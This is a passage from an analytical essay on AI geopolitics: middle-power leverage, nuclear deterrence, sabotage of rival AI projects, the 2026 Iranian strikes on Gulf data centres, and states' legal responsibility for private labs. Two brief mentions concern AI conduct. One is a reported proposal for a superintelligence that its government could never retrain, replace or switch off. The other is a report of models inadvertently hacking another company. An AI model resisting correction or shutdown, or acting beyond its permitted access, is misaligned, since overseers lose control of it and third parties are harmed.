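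A country's threat to switch to China is credible only if China's offer is worth more than the American protection it would lose plus whatever else the United States still provides. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea probably could not make this threat credibly except in desperate circumstances, because China is the power they most need protection from. The Netherlands and the Gulf states have more freedom to switch. A harsh American cut-off would make switching more attractive to all of them, so the threat becomes more credible the worse the United States treats its allies.

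Forethought and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* disagree less than they appear to, because they consider middle powers' leverage for different demands. Suppose a chip embargo would reduce what the United States hopes to gain from superintelligence by a fifth. The United States wouldn't give up superintelligence to avoid that loss, but it would probably share access to its models if sharing reduced the gain by only a twentieth. Middle powers may therefore have enough leverage to get a place in the American system, but not enough to stop the race.

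Even that place may not last, because a United States with superintelligence might no longer need anyone else's chips and could then break its promises. Forethought suggests that, as a much later step, allies demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. This would give allies the MAIM threat, but with the means of attack agreed in advance. The United States would have little reason to accept this while it was winning, and the allies would need to act before it became strong enough to remove the switches.

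As a backup, Forethought proposes that the United States train superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. The United States could still grow as rich as it liked. But the limit would hold only if the US government could never retrain, replace or switch off the system, which means permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Forethought admits that this might seem insane to Americans and would be hard to verify.

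A commenter on the plan suggested a more drastic way to gain leverage, which is for Britain to take over DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, since both are still UK companies. Britain would legally own them, but it could not seize data centres in other countries or force researchers to stay. The United States could respond by cutting off British access to every other American model.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect a country that lost the race?

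If superintelligence could neutralise nuclear arsenals, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, Russia and France could lose both the race to build it and their security. The political scientist James Fearon disputes the premise in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Fearon builds on Schelling's point that a country can use nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, it is fairly safe from invasion, and America's far larger arsenal hasn't noticeably helped America change the regime's behaviour. Fearon compares conflict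 before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

AI would end this situation only if it let its owner destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one attack or block nearly every weapon the enemy launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys cheaply, and a cyberattack on its command systems would probably disable them only temporarily.

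A perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and a country that can't get missiles through could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities or send them by sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control people's minds could defeat all of these measures. But he argues that if one may assume AI can do anything, the only policy that makes sense is trying to destroy AI research everywhere.

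His argument applies best to large, well-hidden forces. Suppose AI gives an attacker a 90% chance of finding and destroying each hidden submarine or launcher. The attacker would then have a 90% chance of eliminating a force of one, but only a 0.5% chance of eliminating a force of 50. This assumes the chances are independent, but a breakthrough in detecting submarines could expose many at once. Russia is much closer to the second case than Britain, which normally keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol. Smaller nuclear powers may have to expand or disperse their arsenals to stay safe, and Fearon warns that such arms racing has its own dangers.

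If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country can lose the AI race without losing its independence. Lawfare concludes more broadly that the winner won't "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI disrupts nuclear deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins. Countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany, would still depend on an ally's promise to use its own on their behalf.

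Nuclear weapons would do less to protect an AI project. They might deter a missile strike on a French or Indian data centre, but France could hardly threaten nuclear war over an unexplained software failure or because Nvidia had stopped selling it chips. Using them to stop someone else's project would also be difficult. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls any nuclear red lines on AI "hazy and terminal", hazy because no clear event marks the point of danger and terminal because a country couldn't escalate in small steps. Fearon's auction suggests that it could, by gradually raising the risk of war or using nuclear weapons in a limited way. But if nobody can tell where the line is, the other side still wouldn't know when to stop.

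### Russia and preventive war

A country that expects to lose everything may prefer to fight while it still can. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as their example, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says the same of any superpower that is clearly falling behind. According to the paper, an attack is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide how far it has advanced, because the laggard can then tell when its last chance is approaching.

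Suppose Russia's leaders value their country's present security at 1 and its complete subjection at 0. Let *q* be the probability they assign to a rival's superintelligence leading to subjection, and *v* the value they place on attacking now. Attacking looks better to them if *v* is greater than 1 − *q*. If they expect an attack to lead to nuclear war, *v* might be 0.05, and they would attack only if they thought subjection more than 95% likely. If they expect a limited strike to stay limited, *v* might be 0.5, and a probability just over 50% would be enough. The greatest danger may come from leaders who think that losing the race would probably lead to subjection and that they could keep a war limited.

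Fearon's argument should lower *q*, since Russia's arsenal would still protect the country, but only if Russia's leaders believe this. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, even if they are wrong, and Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

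Other countries' actions also affect *v*. Russia would need to stop both the American and the Chinese projects, which makes war less attractive. But American efforts to harden data centres and protect models against Chinese spies would also close off Russia's milder options of sabotage and theft. Measures that work well between two superpowers could therefore push a third nuclear power towards war.

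### Which strategies for middle powers rest on threats?

Many middle powers will probably choose a superpower as their patron. Chatham House describes a version of this strategy in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance, the wager would succeed 24% of the time. But neutrality may be no better, because a neutral country would also suffer from a war or a loss of control. Because the ally makes no threat of its own, the strategy gives it no protection if the patron breaks its word.

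Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie sort futures by how fast frontier AI progresses and how much better the best systems are than cheap or open alternatives. They call the four combinations Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. When the best systems are only slightly better, a superpower can't do much harm by cutting a country off from them, so a middle power needs to adopt AI well more than it needs to make threats.

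In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some middle powers seek a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. This leverage rests on an implied threat to stop supplying. They consider it useful in almost every future and most useful where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. But a country can't acquire it quickly. Taiwan's strength in chips goes back to investments in the early 1980s, and a country that waits until Chokepoint World arrives will probably be too late.

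*Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) proposes a coalition that relies much less on threats. No middle power can match the United States or China alone, but Brookings argues that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology through binding commitments to buy from one another, within or alongside Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. They would not aim for self-sufficiency. Pooled purchasing would give suppliers outside the superpowers a market large enough to survive. This would raise *h*, the value of staying out of the race in the earlier inequality, and so make middle powers easier to deter from racing, but it would not directly deter a superpower.

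The strategy that relies most on threats comes from *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. Members of a system of verified limits on AI would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside it, and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider moved on to more dangerous research, members would raise their penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as an imminent armed attack, which would let them claim a right to use force in self-defence.

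Acting together is meant to spread any retaliation across the group, which would reduce the temptation to leave enforcement to others. The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population, so that no country has to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

Even so, a coalition that large would have to cut trade with both the United States and China, unless one of them joined. The sequel suggests that as the coalition grows, each superpower may see that it could badly weaken the other by joining. It also concedes that once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, even complete isolation may not be enough, and members may need "more extreme measures". Few middle powers could attack a superpower's data centres and survive the response. Those that might,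 such as France and India, have nuclear weapons, and the earlier paper called such nuclear threats "exceedingly shaky".

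## Can a state protect AI projects and data centres on an ally's soil?

Most countries that host data centres can't deter a great power alone, so they rely on a stronger ally that threatens to respond if they are attacked. This is called extended deterrence. The United States can probably deter an open, unprovoked attack on a large American data centre abroad. But it could not protect data centres in the Gulf in 2026, once it was at war with Iran, and promising retaliation would do little against covert sabotage anywhere.

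### Why a promise to fight for someone else is harder to believe

A country under invasion usually fights, because otherwise it loses its territory, but its patron can stay out. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and built France's own nuclear force.

Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from an attack and lose *L* if the patron retaliated, and it expects retaliation with probability *q*. The attacker holds back only if *qL* is greater than *G*. If *q* is 0.9 for an attack on the patron's own soil, *L* need only be a little larger than *G*. If *q* is 0.3 for an attack on an ally, *L* must be more than three times *G*. The patron could compensate by threatening something worse, but extreme threats on another country's behalf are even harder to believe.

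Schelling's answer was to station troops as a tripwire. The Western troops in Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and no American president could have ignored their deaths. A tripwire raises *q* by making it very hard for the patron to stay out.

Glenn Snyder argued in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) that allies fear both abandonment, in which the partner doesn't come to help, and entrapment, in which the partner drags them into its own war. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because a government that ties itself closely to its patron is less likely to face an enemy alone but more likely to suffer for the patron's quarrels.

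*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, examines 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to prevent a threatened attack on another country. Deterrence succeeded in 31 of them (57%), and in 34 of the 58 cases on a later list by Huth. It tended to succeed when the defender had close economic and military ties with the threatened country and strong forces nearby. The defender's nuclear weapons and its behaviour in past crises made little difference.

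Formal alliances were, oddly, associated with failed deterrence. Fearon's explanation is that a challenger willing to threaten a great power's ally has already taken the alliance into account. The data also leave out countries that never made a threat because the guarantee deterred them. If 100 governments are tempted to attack an ally, the guarantee deters 80 from making a threat, and 57% of the other 20 back down in the crisis, the guarantee works about 91% of the time. The 57% is also doubtful because Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the cases in 1990 and accepted fewer than a fifth as real attempts at extended deterrence.

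### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. A nearby strike also damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, then blamed drones the next day (w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*). Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge* that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Banks, businesses and consumers in the region lost services.

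Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). State media also published a list of "enemy" infrastructure linked to American companies, including Nvidia and Palantir (Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*).

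Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain service again in late March (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). At the start of April the Guards threatened American companies, and a day later a strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). This time the Guards gave a different reason for the strike, the "assassinations" of Iranians (Xinhua, *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain*, 2026). They also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai's government denied (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). Shrapnel from an interception did slightly damage an Oracle building there (Atalan, *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*).

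A ceasefire was in force by the end of April, when Amazon expected repairs to its cloud region in the Emirates to take several months. Its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). After days of strikes in June, Iran and the US agreed to stop and return to talks (The Straits Times, *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026). By July 10 President Trump had declared the ceasefire over, while agreeing to more talks (Abraham, *Ceasefire over, talks on*).

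Iran then struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded strikes at Askar on July 18 and 21 and at Zallaq on July 24, according to ICT Business. The Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed the infrastructure (Aaj News, *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Bloomberg found damage at both places in independent satellite images (OODA Loop, *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*). On July 28, after a brief pause in the fighting, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces, which intercepted all of them (Finley, *The US says it thwarted an Iranian missile attack*, 2026).

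In mid-September, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon said that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring service (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had already restored their operations elsewhere from backups or copies.

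### How far the strikes test a guarantee

Deterrence depends on the difference between what a state suffers if it acts and what it suffers if it doesn't. On March 1 that difference was small for Iran, because American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing it and would not have stopped if it had not attacked Amazon's data centres. Suppose that a peacetime attack on a data centre would start a war that did Iran 100 units of harm. During such a war, the same attack might add 5. A threat that is enough to deter a state in peacetime may therefore not be enough in wartime, and the strikes are poor evidence of what Iran would have done in peace.

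Amazon had operated in Bahrain since 2019 and in the Emirates since 2022 without an attack like this. That could mean American protection worked, or only that Iran had no reason to attack.

A closer test came in September 2019, when drones struck two Saudi oil facilities and disrupted nearly half of the country's production. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* notes that the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, claimed the attack. Washington blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. The United States responded with sanctions and extra troops but no military strike. This is discouraging for Gulf hosts, because the United States and Iran were not at war, the target was hugely valuable, and thin deniability was still enough to avoid a military response.

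The war tested air defence more thoroughly. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman 2026) reports that Iran launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones through May 6, and that 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. Soliman concludes that defending data centres is "eminently feasible", but that is too optimistic for any single site that an attacker is determined to hit. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, 14 drones have an even chance of at least one hit and 45 have a 90% chance. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the energy company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. At that price, 45 drones cost $225,000, and even at ten times the price they would cost far less than the facility. One hit may not destroy a large campus, though, and a site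 with its own defences might do better than the national average.

Data centres also make weak tripwires because, unlike soldiers' lives, the services they provide can often be restored elsewhere. Amazon advised its customers to move to other regions, and most eventually did. That limited the harm to the United States, but it also made it easier for Washington to treat the loss as ordinary war damage. A large cluster in the middle of training a frontier model would be harder to replace, so its loss would put more pressure on a president to respond.

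The strikes were also meant to deter others from building in the Gulf, but the host governments held firm. The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said in May that his country was "doubling down" on American technology. Soliman argues that a few drones getting through won't drive out state investors with long horizons, and notes that Brookfield, a Canadian investor, confirmed a $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar.

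Companies were more cautious. AWS and Microsoft looked into moving work from the Gulf to India and Singapore, and Indian data centres received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks, according to Atalan. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was meant to take a fifth of the capacity, and the Emirates were considering underground sites (Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). The war may not be the only reason for OpenAI's delay, but even a determined host can lose a project if its tenants or their insurers are frightened.

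### What the United States has promised

In May 2025 Trump announced agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres. The Gulf states now plan a combined 8–10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, according to Soliman. The defence commitments are in separate documents.

| Host | Main AI plans or sites | American defence commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus, including OpenAI's 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Status as a "major defense partner" |
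| Saudi Arabia | State-owned Humain, aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | Strategic Defense Agreement and status as a major non-NATO ally (2025) |
| Qatar | $20 billion venture with Brookfield | Executive order treating an armed attack as a threat to American security (2025) |
| Bahrain | Amazon's cloud region | Agreement to consult if Bahrain faces outside aggression (2023) |

Washington made all of these commitments without a treaty ratified by the Senate, and none has the weight of the NATO treaty. The executive order on Qatar has the strongest public wording. It covers attacks on "critical infrastructure", which would plausibly include a large data centre, and mentions military measures if necessary. But a later president can cancel an executive order with a signature. The United States also cut its troop numbers in the region during indirect talks with Iran, according to CBS News' *Iran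 War Updates*. In Schelling's terms, those cuts weaken the tripwire.

The chip deals mostly place conditions on the hosts. When Washington approved exports of advanced Nvidia chips to Humain and the Emirati company G42 in late 2025, it required both to follow strict security and reporting rules, partly to keep the chips out of China (CSIS). Qatar and the Emirates have also joined Pax Silica.

The investment could still lead to a defence commitment. Brookings compares the Gulf with Taiwan, whose chip factories give the United States an extra reason to care about its defence. If American companies put training clusters abroad that would take years to rebuild, Washington might be obliged to defend them. Huth and Russett's results suggest that ties of this kind make a defence guarantee more believable. Such ties would also give the host leverage over the United States in a dispute, and Brookings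 suggests deciding which kinds of computing can safely go to which countries.

States seem to have strong reasons to keep frontier training at home. A training run does not need to be near users, and an attack could set it back by months. A service that answers users' questions benefits from being near them and can move if attacked.

### When the ally builds its own frontier project

Those data centres mostly serve American companies. An ally might instead try to build its own frontier system, which its patron could fear as much as any rival would.

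Promising to defend the project would expose the patron to severe entrapment. If China feared an Emirati bid for superintelligence, it would see an American guarantee as support for that bid. The guarantee would also undercut MAIM, which works only if states can disable a dangerous project without starting a war. A patron that treats such sabotage as an attack on itself lets its allies race to build superintelligence under its protection.

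The patron could protect ordinary data centres and exclude projects that cross a declared limit, but this would tell enemies when the ally has no protection. In a January 1950 speech, the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, left South Korea outside the line that American forces would hold in Asia. North Korea invaded that June, though historians disagree about how much the speech mattered. For AI the exclusion might be worth the risk, since an ally that knew it would lose protection by crossing the limit would have a reason not to cross it.

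A patron may prefer to stop an ally's project rather than protect it, as the United States did with South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. President Park Chung-hee began the programme in secret because he feared abandonment after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. South Korea backed down after Washington put the alliance in question, which helped to end the programme, and pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant that could have supplied plutonium. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that West Germany likewise depended too heavily on American troops to defy Washington over nuclear weapons.

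The last option is to offer something in return for restraint. In the Washington Declaration of 2023, the United States gave South Korea a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its promise not to build nuclear weapons. The declaration came half a century after Park's programme, so the bargain evidently needs renewing from time to time. In 2009, the Emirates gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing in exchange for American civil nuclear cooperation. They also secured the right to ask for new terms if Washington gave a neighbour a better deal.

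An AI version would offer chips and access to the best models in exchange for a promise not to train beyond some limit, with inspections of the ally's data centres. Part of this trade already exists. G42 gave up its Chinese technology under American pressure and later received American chips, but it accepted limits on its suppliers, not on how advanced its models could be.

A country under a nuclear guarantee hopes never to need its patron's weapons, but an ally with access to its patron's AI would use it every day, and the patron could cut it off at any time. This makes cheating easier to punish, but it also makes the offer worth less to an ally that doubts the patron. By the previous section's inequality, the chance of stopping a project must exceed 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of not trying. Here *h* is the value of access, say 0.6, multiplied by the chance that the patron keeps its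 word. If that chance is 90%, *h* is 0.54 and the patron needs a more than 46% chance of stopping the project. If it is 50%, *h* is 0.3 and the patron needs more than 70%. Washington's decision to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 probably made every ally less willing to give up its own project.

The United States may not have to offer Gulf states much, because it can stop most projects there by withholding chips. But Gulf states could turn to China, which sells less advanced technology with fewer conditions. What the United States offers matters more with allies that have their own chip industries, such as South Korea and Japan.

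### A covert attack in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company is training a frontier model in Abu Dhabi. China, which fears the model, tampers with the cooling software. Pumps fail at the worst moments, and the company loses three months of work.

The company, the Emirates and the United States have all suffered a loss but want different responses. The company may call the failure an equipment fault to avoid alarming its investors. The Emirates have a reputation for safety to protect and do a lot of business with China. The United States has lost part of its lead, but it will retaliate only if it learns that the failure was sabotage, identifies the saboteur and decides that the case is worth a confrontation.

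The table below uses invented figures to compare the effect of secrecy with the effect of distance. Washington recognises covert sabotage 60% of the time and, in half of those cases, correctly names China as the attacker. It retaliates for a known attack 70% of the time if the site is in Texas and 40% of the time if it is in Abu Dhabi.

| Attack | Chance of retaliation | Retaliation must cost China more than |
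|---|---|---|
| Open, in Texas | 70% | 1.4 times its gain |
| Open, in Abu Dhabi | 40% | 2.5 times its gain |
| Covert, in Texas | 21% | 4.8 times its gain |
| Covert, in Abu Dhabi | 12% | 8.3 times its gain |

Secrecy weakens this guarantee more than distance does. A firmer American promise to the Emirates could at best raise the last row to the level of the third, a covert attack in Texas, which would still be hard to deter. Anonymity is a serious problem for a guarantor, even if it does MAIM little harm, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

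If Washington identified China as the saboteur, bombing a Chinese data centre over a ruined training run would risk a war between nuclear powers. Sabotaging a Chinese project in return would be more proportionate, but if the United States had accepted MAIM, China could say its own sabotage was permitted under that regime. The most likely response is probably sanctions, better security and a decision to train the next model in the United States.

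Spare computing capacity would help more than a threat of retaliation. If the company could resume the run in Texas after one month instead of three, China would gain a third as much, and the retaliation needed to deter it would fall from 8.3 to about 2.8 times the gain from a three-month interruption. The United States would have a strong reason to keep a promise of spare capacity, because doing so would protect its own lead.

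The Emirates, however, would lose the project. Atalan suggests that Gulf states provide backup capacity for one another, so that Saudi Arabia or Qatar could take over work from a damaged Emirati site. Frontier training would need far more standby chips than ordinary cloud services do, and the same war could reach all three countries. Still, before agreeing to host such a project, an Emirati government would do better to bargain for backup capacity and a contract that returns the work after repairs than for a promise of retaliation.

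## Can a state be held responsible for a private company's AI project?

Under international law, a government is rarely responsible for what a private AI company builds, at least until the project harms another country. A rival can still threaten the government, but the threat works only if the government knows what the company is doing, can stop it, and would rather stop it than suffer what the rival threatens. In 2026 the US government got its leading companies to pause one line of research, but neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly halted a whole frontier project.

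### Threatening a company through its government

Hendrycks and colleagues describe threats between states, but they note that many of the world's most powerful corporations are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. A state that threatens a rival government over one of these projects is asking it to restrain a private company.

Let *D* be what the government loses by trying to stop the company, *E* the harm it expects from the rival if the project continues, and *a* the chance that the attempt succeeds. Trying is worthwhile only if *aE* is greater than *D*. *E* must therefore be more than about 1.1 times *D* if the attempt has a 90% chance of success, and more than about 3.3 times *D* if it has a 30% chance. A government that doesn't know about the project won't try to stop it.

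Sabotage hits the company directly, so a firm that expects to lose a data centre worth billions might hold back without any order from its government. But the firm counts only its own losses. Suppose a project has an expected profit of $10 billion, even allowing for sabotage, but adds $50 billion to everyone else's expected losses from war. The company would go ahead, while a government that counted both figures would stop it. Threats that reach beyond the data centre therefore need to be directed at a government.

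### When private conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of private persons is not normally attributable to the state, but three exceptions could matter for AI companies:

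- Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison. A laboratory training a commercial model has no such authority.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The test in Article 8 is hard to meet. In the 1980s the United States financed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did, because nobody had proved that it had effective control of the operations in which they committed abuses. Chip licences and defence contracts won't make a government responsible for an AI company's project, since even heavy subsidies to an armed group weren't enough.

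The power to forbid research is not the same as directing it, but a government could begin to direct a laboratory's research by supervising it more closely. If an intelligence agency chose which problems a company's researchers worked on, their work might well become the state's own conduct. Tighter control makes a government better able to respond to a threat, but also more responsible for what the company does.

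The best-known example of a state adopting private conduct as its own is Iran's response to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice (1980) found that the militants had not at first acted for Iran, although Iran had failed in its duty to protect the embassy. Their conduct became Iran's once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved the occupation and decided to prolong it. A president would not adopt a company's AI project in this sense by praising its new model, but would come closer by refusing to halt the project and using it to extract concessions from other countries.

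Even if a rival proved that a state was responsible for a company's AI project, it would have no legal case, because no treaty forbids training a powerful model. A state that has been legally wronged may respond with countermeasures, which are non-violent steps that would otherwise be illegal. If the project broke no obligation, sabotaging it is not a countermeasure, and a missile strike could never be one because it is violent. Refusing to sell chips is usually legal, so it doesn't need to qualify as a countermeasure.

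### The duty to prevent harm

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to restrain a private party. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. They required "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

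Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never settled who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them and held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. Similarly, a government might be held responsible for an AI project on its territory even if nobody could establish who was running it, as long as the evidence showed that the government knew about it.

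The International Law Association (2014) traces this duty of due diligence back further, to the *Alabama* arbitration among others. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards had built warships to sell to the Confederacy, and in 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop the ships from leaving.

McIntyre explains in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the duty concerns how a state behaved, and a state that took reasonable care may owe nothing even if harm follows. What counts as reasonable care can be uncertain. *State Complicity in Acts Perpetrated by Private Actors* is about cases that fall between failing to prevent harm and controlling whoever causes it. A government that supplied a reckless laboratory with cheap power and classified data would probably be one of these cases.

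The duty of due diligence fits AI accidents fairly well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a similar accident now shut down hospitals in another country, the US government could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the risk. The duty is much less useful to a country that fears domination, because that country would be objecting that the project might succeed and could not prove an injury until it was too late to stop it.

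### The standard for harbouring terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush declared that the United States would treat those who harboured terrorists like the terrorists. The Taliban, who controlled most of Afghanistan, refused to hand over Osama bin Laden, and the United States attacked in October. The United States relied on the fact that the Taliban had let al-Qaeda use their territory and had refused a demand to act, so it did not need to argue that they had directed the September 11 attacks.

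A rival could adapt this standard to AI by announcing that it will hold responsible any government that knowingly hosts a project past some limit and refuses to stop it. This standard would be easier to apply than Article 8 and would give the government a clear choice. But in 2001, al-Qaeda had just killed almost 3,000 people, and the UN Security Council had already demanded bin Laden's surrender. A company training a model would have attacked nobody, so far fewer countries would accept the use of force. Afghanistan was also weak, and even then the Taliban refused to comply. No country could enforce such a standard against the United States or China by invading.

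### Washington's hold over its companies

The clearest recent test of American control concerned code-breaking. Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical flaws in some of the encryption that secures internet traffic while testing their unreleased models, according to their joint statement of December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the flaws to the government. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, then asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the original newspaper account.

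Sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work on AI-powered cryptography had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had paused.

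The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done, and called encryption "a little bit of special case".

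The companies seem to have complied with a request whose legal force Reuters could not establish, which is good evidence that Washington can stop a particular kind of research quickly. The government failed to control advanced encryption programs in the 1990s, but frontier AI research depends on a few companies with enormous amounts of compute, which are much easier to find than everyone with a copy of a program. Washington had also restricted access to Anthropic's best models in June, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. But none of these cases required a company to stop training its next model, and Altman's comment suggests that the companies might resist a broader demand.

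The government's knowledge is less certain because it learned of the weaknesses from the companies. The NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, according to VandeHei, but the laboratories otherwise police themselves. A government that depends on their reports can't know more than they do, and OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face incident shows that a developer may be slow to understand what its own models are doing.

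Washington's willingness is the hardest of the three to judge. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. A general halt of that length would use up two-thirds of such a lead. The NSA accepted the delay in one field partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. Washington has shown that it will restrain its companies when it thinks this protects an American advantage, but a rival can infer little from that about whether it would give one up under foreign pressure.

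VandeHei compares the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". If Washington quietly stopped a project that China feared, Chinese officials might not find out and could sabotage the company anyway.

Congress may replace some of these informal powers with law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models:

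- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the government this power without also setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

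None of these proposals is law yet. The SAFE AI Act would probably do the most for deterrence, because rivals fear what a company could do with a system before releasing it. Requiring approval only at release would be too late to stop an intelligence recursion inside a laboratory.

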